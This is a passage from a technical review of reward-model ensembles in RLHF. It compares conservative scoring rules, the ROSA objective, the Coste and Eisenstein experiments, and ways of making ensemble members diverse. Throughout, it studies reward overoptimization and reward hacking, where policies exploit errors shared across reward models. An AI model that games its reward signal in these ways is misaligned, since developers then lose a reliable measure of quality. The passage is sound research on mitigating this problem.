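Banerjee and colleagues also narrowed the rating scale from 1–100 to 1–10, which made the variance more similar across texts. The ratio of ordinary PPO's variance between policies to the new method's fell from 4.5 to 1.8. This fits the earlier point that variance is useful only if it differs between responses.

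### What pessimism costs

Disagreement can mean that a response is bad, or that it is good and unlike anything in the training data. We can add a response D to the worked example, with scores of 5, 1, 3, 0 and 2 and a true reward equal to their mean, 2.2. The mean and median rank D above A. UWO gives D 0.72, the mean minus the standard deviation gives it 0.48, and the minimum gives it 0, so all three conservative rules select A, whose true reward is 1.2 points lower.

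Coste and colleagues acknowledge that WCO can hurt performance because it is so conservative, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that taking the minimum performed worse overall than their other rules. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) argues more generally that too much pessimism underestimates good policies, so training excludes them. It criticizes KL penalties for the same reason and proposes building pessimism into the reward model itself.

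*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which applies a pessimism penalty to best-of-n sampling, sets two conditions for the penalized reward. It should never exceed the true reward, and it should be close to the true reward for good responses. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward would meet the first condition but would be useless. The paper's penalty is meant to be small for responses typical of the policy and large for atypical ones, so it meets the second condition only if good responses are typical, and an unusually good one may not be.

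*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies reasoning models that first learn from a fixed dataset and then continue with reinforcement learning. Stronger conservatism in the first stage keeps the policy closer to its starting point, which researchers generally assume makes the second stage safer. The paper argues that it can instead increase reward hacking in the second stage, when the policy reaches responses unlike the reward models' training data. This concerns the policy's early training rather than the rule for combining scores, so it is not evidence against WCO or UWO themselves.

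A conservative objective can also penalize differences between raters as if they were gaps in the models' knowledge. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) separates these. Each of its reward models predicts a distribution of scores, and the width of the distribution represents differences between raters. A developer could therefore penalize only the disagreement between models.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) deliberately discounts the reward by combining the spread of an ensemble's value estimates with the spread of several human ratings. It assumes that these two spreads limit how wrong the reward can be. This assumption fails when errors are shared. The discount also penalizes responses that some people love and others dislike.

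The reward may already reflect disagreement among raters. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* found that a Bradley-Terry model trained on the split among raters gives smaller score gaps than one trained on majority labels. Adding an output for the variance didn't separate quality from disagreement, because the reward and variance outputs remained strongly correlated until the researchers added some coarse extra labels. Without such labels, a variance penalty may partly penalize quality.

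Variance-aware PPO has this problem in its six tests without an ensemble. The ranges represented differences in taste among imagined people, so the method penalised the policy for favouring writing that divides opinion. Lower variance could simply mean blander text, and the reported averages would not show this.

### Using uncertainty to diversify the policy

If several reward functions are plausible, a policy can hedge by producing different responses that suit different ones. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose an objective called ROSA (Randomized Objectives, Set Actions) that does this. In its main version, the policy generates n responses, the algorithm draws a reward function R at random, and only the best response under that function counts:

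maximize E[ max(R(x, y₁), …, R(x, yₙ)) ]

Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, each giving 1 point to a different response and 0 to everything else. If the policy produces response i with probability pᵢ, the chance that at least one of n samples earns the point under function i is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. When n is at least 2, each increase in pᵢ adds less than the last, so the average chance across the functions is highest when every favoured response has probability 1/m. The mean rule gives the same score to that policy and to one that always gives the same favoured response. The minimum rule gives every response zero, so it provides no guidance.

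When the reward functions have unequal probabilities, the policy favours the more likely ones. If two functions have probabilities of 80% and 20%, the best policy for n = 2 samples produces their preferred responses 80% and 20% of the time. For n = 4, the split is about 61% to 39%, because extra samples make it easier to include both preferred responses.

In one experiment, a small network generated sequences of integers under two opposed rewards. The first was +1 if every integer had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number of the prompt, −1 if every integer had the opposite parity, and 0 for a mixture. The second reversed the signs. The two rewards average to zero for every sequence, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training, but with ROSA it learned to produce both all-matching and all-opposite sequences. Maximizing the minimum of the two rewards would have favored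 a mixture, which scores 0 under both, over either of these, which scores −1 under one.

GX-Chen and colleagues also compared ROSA with conservative objectives. They trained Gemma 2, a 2-billion-parameter language model, on mathematics problems that each had eight judges. Each judge gave 1 point to an answer that matched its target, and six, three or one of the eight had the right target. ROSA was more robust to the wrong judges than ordinary training, the minimum, or the mean minus the standard deviation. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, policies trained with ROSA were also more likely to find a correct answer within a given number of attempts.

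The design puts the conservative rules at a severe disadvantage. Some judges were always wrong, so no answer could be accepted by all eight, and the minimum was zero for every answer. If a share q of the judges accepts an answer, the mean minus the standard deviation is q − √(q(1 − q)), which is positive only when q is more than half. The right answer gets 0.32 with six correct judges but −0.11 with three. An answer that no judge accepts gets 0, so in the second case training pushes the policy away from the right answer. UWO with λ = 0.5 would have given the right answer a positive reward in every case, but GX-Chen and colleagues did not test that rule.

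ROSA has the opposite weakness, because it rewards responses that any one member scores highly. Suppose the policy can produce only A or B from the worked example, all five members have equal weight, and n = 2. Having B in the sample adds 4.9 points to the first member's score, and having A adds 3.9 points to the other four members' combined score. The optimal policy under ROSA therefore produces B, the bad response that one member overrates, about 56% of the time. This hedging makes sense when the members represent different preferences that could each be right, or when someone can check several answers and keep the best. It offers little protection against a single reward model with a large error.

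## What experiments show about low and high diversity

Two studies from 2023 optimized policies against ensembles and reached different conclusions. Coste and colleagues built all their members from one pretrained model, varied only the finetuning seed, and concluded that conservative objectives practically eliminate overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Eisenstein and colleagues compared such finetune ensembles with pretrain ensembles, whose members were pretrained separately. The pretrain ensembles did better, but some overoptimization remained. It is puzzling that a variance penalty worked for Coste and colleagues, because members that share a pretrained model should make similar errors, so their scores should vary little where they are wrong.

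### Five seeds of one model

Coste and colleagues finetuned a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family of language models on 10,000 demonstrations and used it as the policy. It wrote two responses to each of about 46,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters labelled the better response in each pair. The gold model came from AlpacaFarm, a simulation kit for RLHF research, whose developers had trained it on human preferences. In the main experiments, Coste and colleagues then trained five reward models with 44 million parameters each on these labels.

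Coste and colleagues ran the experiments once with the gold labels intact and once with 25% of them flipped. All five ensemble members trained on identical data, including the flipped labels.

In best-of-n sampling with n = 12,500, mean, WCO and UWO ensembles all raised the final gold score over the average single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the gold score peaked and then fell under the mean but did not decline under WCO or UWO.

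These percentages are hard to interpret because a reward score has no natural zero. A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 is a 75% gain, but if every score were one point higher, the same improvement would be a 21% gain. Win rates avoid this problem. With noisy labels, the responses chosen by the ensembles beat those chosen by a single reward model on about 58% of prompts, where 50% would mean no improvement.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, WCO and UWO reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a penalty of 0.01 stopped it without noticeably reducing performance. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy enough to lower its final quality. Averaging the ensemble's rewards fell in between, and with noisy labels it worked best with a penalty of 0.1. Coste and colleagues also extended some runs from 3,000 to 10,000 steps and raised the label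 noise to 35% in others. The ensembles remained effective in both cases.

These results all measure quality by the gold reward model's scores. The paper includes several of the trained policies' answers to a question about the airport closest to Seattle. The policy trained on a single reward model repeatedly said that the airport is a major hub. The UWO policy repeated itself less, but it put Seattle-Tacoma International Airport about 70 miles east of the city, when it is about 14 miles south. The gold model's score can't reflect that error if the model hasn't learned the airport's location.

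### How many members

Adding a fourth member made a noticeable difference, but a fifth added little in most cases. The shared-error model also predicts diminishing returns. If the members' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by Afrin and Shihab's formula three members are equivalent to 1.50 independent ones, four to 1.60 and five to 1.67.

However, this formula predicts a smooth levelling off rather than a jump between three and four models. The jump may depend on which model was added fourth, because the five seeds behaved quite differently. When Coste and colleagues ran best-of-n against each reward model separately, some overoptimized and others didn't. The model with the highest validation loss was among those that didn't, so validation loss could not have identified the robust models in advance. With an ensemble, the developer at least doesn't have to rely on a single seed.

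### Adding diversity from pretraining

Eisenstein and colleagues used the T5 reward models described earlier, which learned from human labels in the TL;DR and Helpfulness tasks. Every ensemble had five members. To judge the results, they trained a larger reward model, T5-XXL, on the same preference data. The table shows how often it preferred the best of 64 summaries to a summary from the starting policy, with the ensembles using the mean:

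| TL;DR win rate | Base | Large | XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 79.2% | 85.3% |
| Finetune ensemble | 70.0% | 81.4% | 87.3% |
| Pretrain ensemble | 72.1% | 85.0% | 90.0% |

At XL scale, reranking failed to beat the starting policy on 14.7% of prompts with a single reward model, 12.7% with a finetune ensemble and 10.0% with a pretrain ensemble. On Helpfulness, with the best of 32 responses, the XL win rates were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%, respectively.

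As the reward models grew, finetune ensembles achieved a larger share of the pretrain ensembles' gain over a single model. Measured by T5-XXL's average score, the share on TL;DR was 21% at base, 23% at large and 45% at XL. On Helpfulness, it was 38%, 41% and 60%. This fits the earlier finding that XL models with the same pretraining agreed less often on the best response than base models did. If this trend continued, separate pretraining would matter less for larger reward models, but three sizes are too few to establish that.

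A developer could also train one larger reward model instead of an ensemble. Five large models have 3.85 billion parameters in total, compared with 3 billion for a single XL model. On TL;DR, the pretrain ensemble of large models did about as well as the single XL model (85.0% against 85.3%), and on Helpfulness it did slightly better (79.2% against 77.9%). Coste and colleagues found that combining ensembles with larger reward models helped more than either did alone.

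### Weak reward models under strong optimization

Diversity mattered most when Eisenstein and colleagues optimized a policy hard against small reward models. These are T5-XXL's scores for Helpfulness policies trained by reinforcement learning against base reward models:

| KL penalty | Single model | Finetune, mean | Finetune, mean minus SD | Pretrain, mean | Pretrain, mean minus SD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
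| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.34 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 1.22 | 0.64 |

(SD is the standard deviation across members.)

At the weakest penalty, the policy trained with a single reward model scored −0.35, compared with 0.04 for the finetune ensemble and 1.22 for the pretrain ensemble, where both ensembles used the mean of their members' rewards. The pretrain ensemble's policy was also overoptimized, since it had scored 1.75 with a stronger penalty. But it could be optimized further than the other two before its score fell, and its score then fell less.

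The gap is smaller when each method uses its best KL penalty from the table. A single model then scores 1.43, the finetune ensemble 1.50 and the pretrain ensemble 1.75. However, developers need a trustworthy measure of quality to find those penalties. Without one, the ensemble is useful because a poorly chosen penalty hurts it less.

With XL reward models, the benefit of separate pretraining was less clear. On TL;DR with a KL penalty of 0.01, the single model's policy scored 1.73, the finetune ensemble's 2.36 and the pretrain ensemble's 2.37. With a penalty of 0.1, the finetune ensemble's policy scored 1.07 and the pretrain ensemble's 0.96. The same penalty doesn't change every policy by the same amount, so Eisenstein and colleagues also compared rewards at a given KL divergence, and they report that pretrain ensembles consistently outperformed finetune ensembles by that measure. The exception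 was XSum/NLI, a factual summarization task, where both kinds of ensemble helped only slightly, perhaps because all the reward models favoured short summaries.

T5-XXL may rate responses too favorably because it was trained on the same preferences as the models it evaluates. PaLM 2, a general-purpose language model, was therefore also used to compare the XL results with the starting policy's responses. In best-of-n sampling, single reward models again did significantly worse than ensembles on both tasks. The pretrain ensemble's lead over the finetune ensemble was significant on TL;DR but not on Helpfulness. In reinforcement learning, PaLM 2's evaluations showed more overoptimization than T5-XXL's, with win rates falling as the policy moved further from its starting point.

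### Averaging and penalizing disagreement

An ensemble with a conservative objective can beat a single reward model simply because averaging cancels some errors. Only a comparison with the mean shows whether the penalty adds anything. Coste and colleagues give win rates against single reward models, here with noisy labels:

| | Best-of-n, 7M | Best-of-n, 44M | Best-of-n, 1.3B | PPO, 7M | PPO, 1.3B |
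|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 57.7% | 57.8% | 72.3% | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| UWO, λ = 0.5 | 61.3% | 58.2% | 73.8% | 59.0% | 63.1% |

(The column headings give the reward model's size in parameters.)

In best-of-n sampling, averaging accounts for most of the benefit. At 1.3 billion parameters, the mean's win rate was 22.3 points above 50%, and the penalty added only 1.5 more. Under PPO, the penalty accounted for just over half of the benefit at 1.3 billion parameters and nearly all of it at 7 million, where the mean was barely better than a single model. These shares are uncertain because the PPO win rates varied by 3 to 4 points depending on which of the five single models was the opponent.

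The difference between the two methods makes sense because best-of-n can only choose among responses that the starting policy already produces, while PPO changes the policy, which can then produce new ones. If one ensemble member badly overrates some unusual kind of text, the mean score still rewards the policy for producing more of it.

Eisenstein and colleagues found less benefit from conservative rules. Their best-of-n tests covered twelve combinations of two tasks, three model sizes and two kinds of ensemble. In nine of them, the mean got a higher average score from T5-XXL than the median, the minimum or the mean minus the standard deviation. In the other three, all on TL;DR (two with base models and one with large models), the minimum scored highest or tied for highest.

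Hahami and colleagues suggest that taking the minimum score can work less well than taking the mean when an ensemble is too small or its members' errors are too correlated. But in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments, the minimum did worse relative to the mean in the more diverse pretrain ensemble for five of the six combinations of task and size. This is probably because more diverse members also disagree more about good responses, so taking the lowest score penalizes those responses more.

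Hahami and colleagues also argue that the choice of rule should hardly matter under a heavy KL penalty, and this prediction fits the results better. With XL models on Helpfulness and a penalty of 0.3, all the ensembles scored between 0.73 and 0.76 under every rule tested. But the single reward model also scored 0.76, so this may only mean that the policy had moved too little for any reward model's errors to matter.

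### Why the penalty worked despite low diversity

Even a small variance can predict error if it is larger on the responses that the ensemble overrates, and several results from Coste and colleagues suggest that it was.

Some of the five reward models overoptimized and others didn't, depending on the seed. Their errors therefore can't have been identical, so both conservative rules had some disagreement to use.

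The variance also rose during PPO. With noisy labels, it grew to about 2.5 times its initial value when the policy optimized the mean, but by only about 20% under UWO with λ = 0.1. With clean labels, it started much lower, then nearly tripled when the policy optimized the mean and increased only slightly under UWO. Constant offsets between members depend only on the prompt, not the response, so they can't explain this growth.

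The 20% figure is weak evidence by itself, because UWO trains the policy to avoid variance and would keep variance low even if it had nothing to do with error. The result is persuasive because gold scores ended higher under UWO than under the mean. UWO may have worked merely by keeping the policy close to familiar text, but the KL penalty does that too, and a single model with a KL penalty strong enough to prevent overoptimization ended up with a worse policy.

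Without a KL penalty, even WCO overoptimized, so the ensemble members must have shared some of their errors. The small KL penalty presumably limited how far the policy could exploit those errors.

Eisenstein and colleagues' results with base models show a similar pattern. In the Helpfulness table above, subtracting the standard deviation raised the finetune ensemble's score from 0.04 to 0.24 at the weakest KL penalty, but lowered the pretrain ensemble's from 1.22 to 0.64. On TL;DR with a KL penalty of 0.01, it raised the finetune ensemble's score from −1.31 to −1.19 and lowered the pretrain ensemble's from −0.82 to −0.96. This may be because averaging removes more of the error when models are pretrained separately, so subtracting the standard deviation has less error left to correct and wrongly penalizes more good responses. However, the paper gives no margins of error for these scores, and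 the pattern did not hold with XL models on TL;DR, where subtracting the standard deviation lowered the finetune ensemble's score from 2.36 to 2.17.

### What else differed between the studies

Label noise could explain why ensembles helped in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so they tested both noisy and clean labels. Noise raised the variance across members and increased the benefit of the ensemble. Without noise, they found it hard to produce overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. But the ensembles also helped when the labels were clean. UWO won 60.2% of PPO comparisons with clean labels and 63.0% with noisy ones.

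Noise alone can't explain the difference between the two studies either, because human labels are also noisy. The kind of noise may matter more than the amount. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, regardless of what the responses said. Such flips follow no rule, so a reward model can only memorize them or be thrown off by them, and how this happens can depend on the seed. Random noise should therefore mostly add errors that differ between reward models, whereas raters' systematic mistakes, such as the crowdworkers' preference for dead links, add errors that the models share. Neither study compares the two kinds of noise experimentally.

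Gold labels also simplify the problem, because any bias in the gold model counts as quality rather than error. Eisenstein and colleagues partly attribute their more negative conclusions to their use of real preference data. But their main judge, T5-XXL, was trained on the same human labels as the ensembles and probably shares many of their biases. Overoptimization was still measurable with this judge, so biased labels can't be the whole explanation. The additional overoptimization measured with PaLM 2 may be partly due to such biases, or to PaLM 2's own biases as a judge.

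The two studies also trained their reward models on responses from different sources. In Coste and colleagues' study, the policy generated these responses, so at the start of optimization the reward models scored text similar to their training data. In Eisenstein and colleagues' Helpfulness task, a different language model with 52 billion parameters generated them, so the reward models had to extrapolate from the first step, perhaps all in the same way. Neither study isolated the effect of this difference.

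Small reward models are only a partial explanation. The exceptions on TL;DR suggest that conservative rules help more when the models are weak, and Coste and colleagues' main results come from models with 44 million parameters. But UWO also beat the mean in their tests with 1.3-billion-parameter models, most clearly under PPO. Those models are larger than Eisenstein and colleagues' base and large models.

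The studies also penalized disagreement differently. Eisenstein and colleagues subtracted one standard deviation, while Coste and colleagues' UWO usually subtracted half the variance. If the members' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the deductions are 0.2 and 0.02 points, respectively. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the deductions are 3 and 4.5. Half the variance is the smaller deduction whenever the standard deviation is below 2 points, so UWO deducts very little for minor disagreements and much more for major ones. This could explain why UWO spoiled fewer good responses, but neither study tried both penalties on the same ensemble.

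The studies also differ in how much they optimized. In best-of-n sampling, Coste and colleagues went up to n = 12,500, which allows a KL divergence of up to 8.4 nats, while Eisenstein and colleagues stopped at 64, which allows up to 3.2. Conservative rules therefore had more overoptimization to prevent in Coste and colleagues' experiments. In reinforcement learning, Eisenstein and colleagues trained for longer, with 20,000 steps at each KL penalty to get close to convergence. They point out that Coste and colleagues instead recorded rewards and KL divergence during training, so a policy could have reached a given divergence before getting the best reward possible at that divergence. The run of 10,000 steps partly answers this objection because the ensembles remained stable, but it used only small models and gold labels.

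An experiment would settle most of these questions if it trained finetune and pretrain ensembles of the same size on the same comparisons, labeled once by people and once by a gold model, and optimized policies against each ensemble with both the mean and UWO. There seems to be no published study of this kind.

### Later experiments

Ensembles whose members differ only by random seed remain common. *RewardUQ* calls ensembles the predominant way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and describes varying the seed as the simplest way to build one. Researchers have since repeated parts of the 2023 experiments, mostly with small reward models.

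*Reusing Embeddings*, by Sun, Shen and colleagues (2025), is the largest replication by number of runs. They used Gemma 2B to turn each prompt and response into a list of 2,048 numbers, then trained small neural networks or collections of decision trees to predict the reward from these numbers. Because this avoided finetuning language models, they could train and evaluate 12,000 reward models in under a day without a GPU. Gold reward models labelled between 500 and 10,000 comparisons from Bai and colleagues' helpfulness and harmlessness tasks, with error rates from about 5% to 45%.

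Averaging ten such models improved performance significantly, even though all ten depended on the same numbers from Gemma and so couldn't differ in how they represented a response. The benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the labels were wrong. This supports the view that label noise causes errors that differ between models, which an ensemble can cancel even when its members have much in common. Sun and colleagues attribute the improvement to conservative modelling, but they only averaged the scores and did not test penalties.

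Coste and colleagues left open whether ensembles would help as much when developers keep collecting new preferences during training. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, studied this with the same gold reward model and a Pythia policy with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest policy's responses to 1,000 instructions, trained a new reward model and optimized the policy again. Their ensemble consisted of the reward models from all rounds so far. These models had learned from different responses, so they should have been more diverse than five models trained on identical data with different seeds.

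With reward models of 70 million parameters, using the ensemble's mean did not significantly improve on using the newest reward model alone. Training one reward model on the pooled comparisons from every round worked better. With 160 million parameters, the mean and worst-case optimization (WCO) improved more than any other method and came close to pooling by the fourth round. Some overoptimization remained with every method.

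These results are consistent with a benefit from diversity, because the ensemble members probably differed in quality. A reward model from the first round was not trained on the kind of response that the fourth round's policy writes, so including it adds error as well as diversity. The KL penalty was also only 0.0001, a hundredth of the penalty Coste and colleagues used with their ensembles, so preventing overoptimization depended almost entirely on the reward models.

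Other recent papers cite the 2023 results without replicating them. For example, *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) cites the finding that ensembles reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it, because all members may make the same errors on unfamiliar responses.

The reward models in both original studies are small and old by current standards, and there appears to be no published replication with much larger ones. *RewardUQ* tested reward models with up to 32 billion parameters but trained no policies, so it doesn't show whether a larger ensemble would prevent overoptimization. Larger reward models might benefit less from ensembling because they make fewer errors, or they might gain more from differences between finetuning seeds, as the T5 results suggest. The existing experiments don't show which effect is stronger.

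## Ways to make reward models more diverse

Developers can make reward models differ at any stage, from the start of pretraining to the last layer of the finished model. The earlier the members part, the more their errors can differ, and the more the ensemble usually costs. For five members, the main methods compare as follows:

| Method | What the members share | Training needed | Scoring one response |
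|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pretraining | Architecture, preference data | Five pretraining and five finetuning runs | Five passes |
| Different model families | Preference data | Five finetuning runs | Five passes |
| Different preference data, or subsets of it | Pretrained model | Five finetuning runs | Five passes |
| LoRA adapters | Pretrained weights | Five sets of small matrices | Five passes, one stored model |
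| Separate heads | Everything but the last layer | One finetuning run | One pass |
| Weight averaging | Pretrained model | Five finetuning runs | One pass, one score |

(A pass means running the whole network once on a prompt and a response.)

### Separate pretraining

The members of a pretrain ensemble already represent text using different features before they are trained on any comparisons. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that most methods that need less compute do not address this source of error. Those methods capture the uncertainty that comes from having a finite set of comparisons, but not the uncertainty about which features a model learns in pretraining.

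Pretrain ensembles beat finetune ensembles in most of the tests, but pretraining a large model several times takes a prohibitive amount of compute. Pretraining several smaller models, as Gleave and Irving suggested, takes less compute but makes each member weaker.

### Different model families

Companies have already pretrained many open models separately, with different architectures and text. A developer who finetunes one reward model from Llama, one from Gemma and one from Qwen gets the benefit of separate pretraining without paying for it. These reward models should also differ more than the T5 models did, since those shared an architecture and a corpus. For example, Llama's leaning towards "Freedom" and Gemma's towards "Love" would partly cancel in an average.

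Reward models from different families rarely score on the same scale, so a developer has to standardize their scores before comparing them. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) rescale each model's scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Differences in quality are harder to fix. If one family produces a much worse reward model, the minimum rule lets a low score from that model override higher scores from the others on any response.

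There is little direct evidence on how well mixing model families prevents overoptimization, and one related result is discouraging. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on school math problems without using the correct answers. The Qwen model itself and three frozen models, from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, judged each solution. The reward was the average log-probability the judges gave to the word "Yes". This reward was smoother than one from a single judge, but after an initial improvement, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising.

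Averaging logarithms is already fairly conservative. If three judges assign "Yes" a probability of 90% and the fourth assigns it 1%, the result is equivalent to 29%, whereas the plain average would be 68%. A rising reward therefore suggests most of the judges, and perhaps all of them, came to accept wrong solutions. But the judges were general language models answering a prompt, not reward models trained on preferences, and one of them was the model being trained.

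### Different preference data or raters

Ensemble members can also start from the same pretrained model and train on different comparisons. This can diversify errors that come from a particular group of raters or a narrow set of prompts. The cost is mostly for collecting labels, unless suitable public datasets exist. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024), a paper on averaging the weights of reward models, proposes combining models trained on labels from different groups of raters but does not test this.

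Training reward models on data from different groups of raters may add little diversity if the base model stays the same. When Christian and colleagues finetuned Llama and Gemma on two datasets, the choice of dataset made little difference to the values they measured, while the base model mattered a lot. If the groups want different things, a conservative objective will penalize that disagreement too.

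### Splitting one dataset

A developer with only one dataset can train each ensemble member on a different part of it, though each member then has less data to learn from. Gleave and Irving did this by randomly counting each comparison either twice or not at all for each member. Splitting the data into disjoint parts makes the members differ more.

An idealized case shows what the developer gains and loses. Suppose the only source of error is the limited number of comparisons, and a model's squared error is inversely proportional to how many it sees. If a model trained on the full set has an error of 1, five members give approximately:

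| Training data | Error of each member | Error of the mean score | Variance across members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full set for everyone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Double or nothing | 2 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Five disjoint parts | 5 | 1 | 4 |

When all five members train on the full set of comparisons, they make the same errors, so comparing their scores doesn't reveal those errors. If a model trained on the full set has an error of 1, each member under double or nothing has an error of 2, because it trains on half the comparisons. Any two members share half of their training comparisons, so their errors have a correlation of 0.5, and the mean score has an error of 2 × (0.5 + 0.5/5) = 1.2. With disjoint parts, each member has an error of 5, but the errors are independent, so averaging reduces the error to 1. The mean is then as accurate as a single model trained on the full set, and the members visibly disagree.

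Real reward models are unlikely to do this well. A network trained on too few comparisons may fail to learn a subtle feature, and then every member misses it. Less data also leaves more of the base model's bias in place, and members built on the same base model would share that bias. In Christian and colleagues' experiments, Llama and Gemma reward models needed roughly 100,000 comparisons to become similar, and splitting such a dataset five ways would leave each member with 20,000. If the shortage of data added a shared error of 0.5 in the last row, the error of the mean would rise to 1.5 while the variance stayed at 4.

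Coste and colleagues trained every ensemble member on the full dataset to avoid reducing accuracy. Jeffares and colleagues cite earlier work which found that bootstrapping does not help ensembles of neural networks in general. For language reward models, Gleave and Irving found at most a slight benefit from bootstrapping, too small to distinguish from chance.

Splitting the training data between reward models makes more sense when the developer wants to detect rewards that may be wrong than when they want a more accurate average. One model trained on all the data could supply the reward, and five models trained on disjoint parts could be used only to compute the variance. The variance penalty would need a smaller weight than usual, because models that each saw a fifth of the data disagree by more than the full model's likely error.

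### Separate adapters

A LoRA adapter adds a small correction BA to a layer's frozen weight matrix W, so an ensemble of five reward models needs five pairs of A and B but only one copy of W. This saves memory and training compute. It doesn't save scoring time, because each adapter changes the inputs to later layers and so needs its own forward pass.

LoRA ensemble members have few trainable parameters, so they tend to end up similar. Yuanzhao Zhai and colleagues try to prevent this in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*. For each adapted layer, they stack the members' A matrices and divide the stack's nuclear norm by its Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Training increases this ratio while also teaching the members to predict the raters' choices. During reinforcement learning,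 the reward is the members' mean score minus a multiple of their standard deviation.

The smallest possible example has two adapters, each with a single row of two numbers. Let the first be A₁ = [1, 0]:

| A₂ | Rank of the stack | Singular values | Nuclear ÷ Frobenius norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 0] | 1 | 1.41, 0 | 1.00 |
| [0.995, 0.1] | 2 | 1.41, 0.07 | 1.05 |
| [0.6, 0.8] | 2 | 1.26, 0.63 | 1.34 |
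| [0, 1] | 2 | 1, 1 | 1.41 |

The rank jumps from 1 to 2 as soon as the rows differ in direction at all, while the ratio rises smoothly as their directions diverge. The division matters because doubling every number in the stack would double the nuclear norm without making the adapters more different.

The ratio is less reliable for real adapters, which have several rows, because it also rises when the rows within one adapter become less alike. For example, two identical adapters, each with the rows [1, 0] and [0, 1], have a ratio of 1.41, as high as that of the two most different adapters in the table.

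### Do different weights give different errors?

Making the adapters' rows perpendicular sometimes produces useful disagreement. In the earlier example, a response's accuracy and its number of citations always agree in the training data. Two adapters with perpendicular rows could learn one feature each. They would agree on every training pair but disagree about a response with many citations and little accuracy, which would warn the developer. If the two features were instead the number of words and the number of sentences, the adapters could again learn one each, but both would overrate long answers despite their perpendicular rows.

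The nuclear norm can't tell these cases apart because it doesn't depend on the scores.

Zhai and colleagues train on the members' average score, which also lets one member stay wrong as long as the other compensates. Suppose one member scores the preferred response 5 points above the rejected one, and the other scores it 1 point below. If each member had its own loss, the slope would be 0.007 for the first and 0.73 for the second, so training would mostly correct the second. With the shared loss, the average lead is 2 points and the slope is 0.06 for both members, so training pushes both equally and only weakly.

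Training ensemble members jointly on their average output can also inflate their disagreement artificially, as Jeffares and colleagues found. The extra disagreement did not carry over to new data, and on ImageNet separate training beat joint training by 4 to 14 percentage points of accuracy for all eight architectures they tried. They also report that in two apparent successes of joint training from earlier work, the members had been trained separately by mistake.

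Those networks started from random weights and classified images, so adapters on a pretrained model may behave better. It would be safer to train each adapter on its own preference loss plus the diversity term. Jeffares and colleagues classify several existing methods as this kind of design, but Zhai and colleagues did not test it.

### Results for the diverse LoRA ensemble

Zhai and colleagues ran two tasks with five members each. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used small OPT reward models of about 350 million parameters and had a 6-billion-parameter gold model relabel the comparisons. For Bai and colleagues' helpfulness dialogues, they used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and kept the human labels. "Calibration error" is the figure the paper reports under that name, and lower is better:

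| | Accuracy, OPT | Calibration error, OPT | Accuracy, Llama 2 | Calibration error, Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fully finetuned model | 69.4% | 0.485 | 68.5% | 0.515 |
| LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.480 | 71.0% | 0.496 |
| Diverse LoRA ensemble | 69.7% | 0.481 | 72.0% | 0.485 |

With Llama 2, the LoRA ensemble without the diversity term was 2.5 points more accurate than the single model, and adding the term raised accuracy by another point. The term made no real difference with OPT. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

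The calibration errors are strangely large. A model that gave every comparison a probability of 50% and was right 70% of the time would have an error of only 0.20. The cause is probably the paper's formula, which groups comparisons by the preferred response's score minus the rejected response's. If this difference keeps its sign, every group except one around zero contains only correct predictions or only mistakes. The error then mostly reflects how close the rescaled differences are to zero, so the table provides little evidence about whether the ensembles are less confident when they are wrong.

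The evidence from policy training is more relevant. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the ordinary LoRA ensemble's uncertainty rose sharply between a KL divergence of 0 and 50, where many responses were still good. Because the rise came so early, the uncertainty was little help in recognizing the overoptimized responses that appeared between roughly 50 and 100. The diverse ensemble's uncertainty rose more gradually.

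The policy still overoptimized when it maximized the diverse ensemble's mean score. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean eliminated this overoptimization and raised the gold score in the summary task over four seeds, while the ensemble's own score fell. Zhai and colleagues instead subtract the difference between a response's uncertainty and the running average, so an unusually certain response gets a small bonus.

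They also change the KL penalty by squaring the logarithm of the probability ratio. The usual penalty becomes a reward whenever the policy samples a response that training has made less likely. For example, if the probability has halved, the logarithm is −0.69, and squaring it gives a positive penalty of 0.48.

The full method beat ordinary RLHF on gold score in both tasks. The paper calls the margin large but shows the scores only as curves. The ordinary runs used one fully finetuned reward model, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of averaging, diversity and the penalty. The paper also doesn't compare gold scores between policies trained on the two kinds of LoRA ensemble when both use the penalty. The method more clearly reduced the share of parameters trained, to 4.53% for OPT and 1.25% for Llama 2, although computing the nuclear norm took extra time.

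### Separate heads on one network

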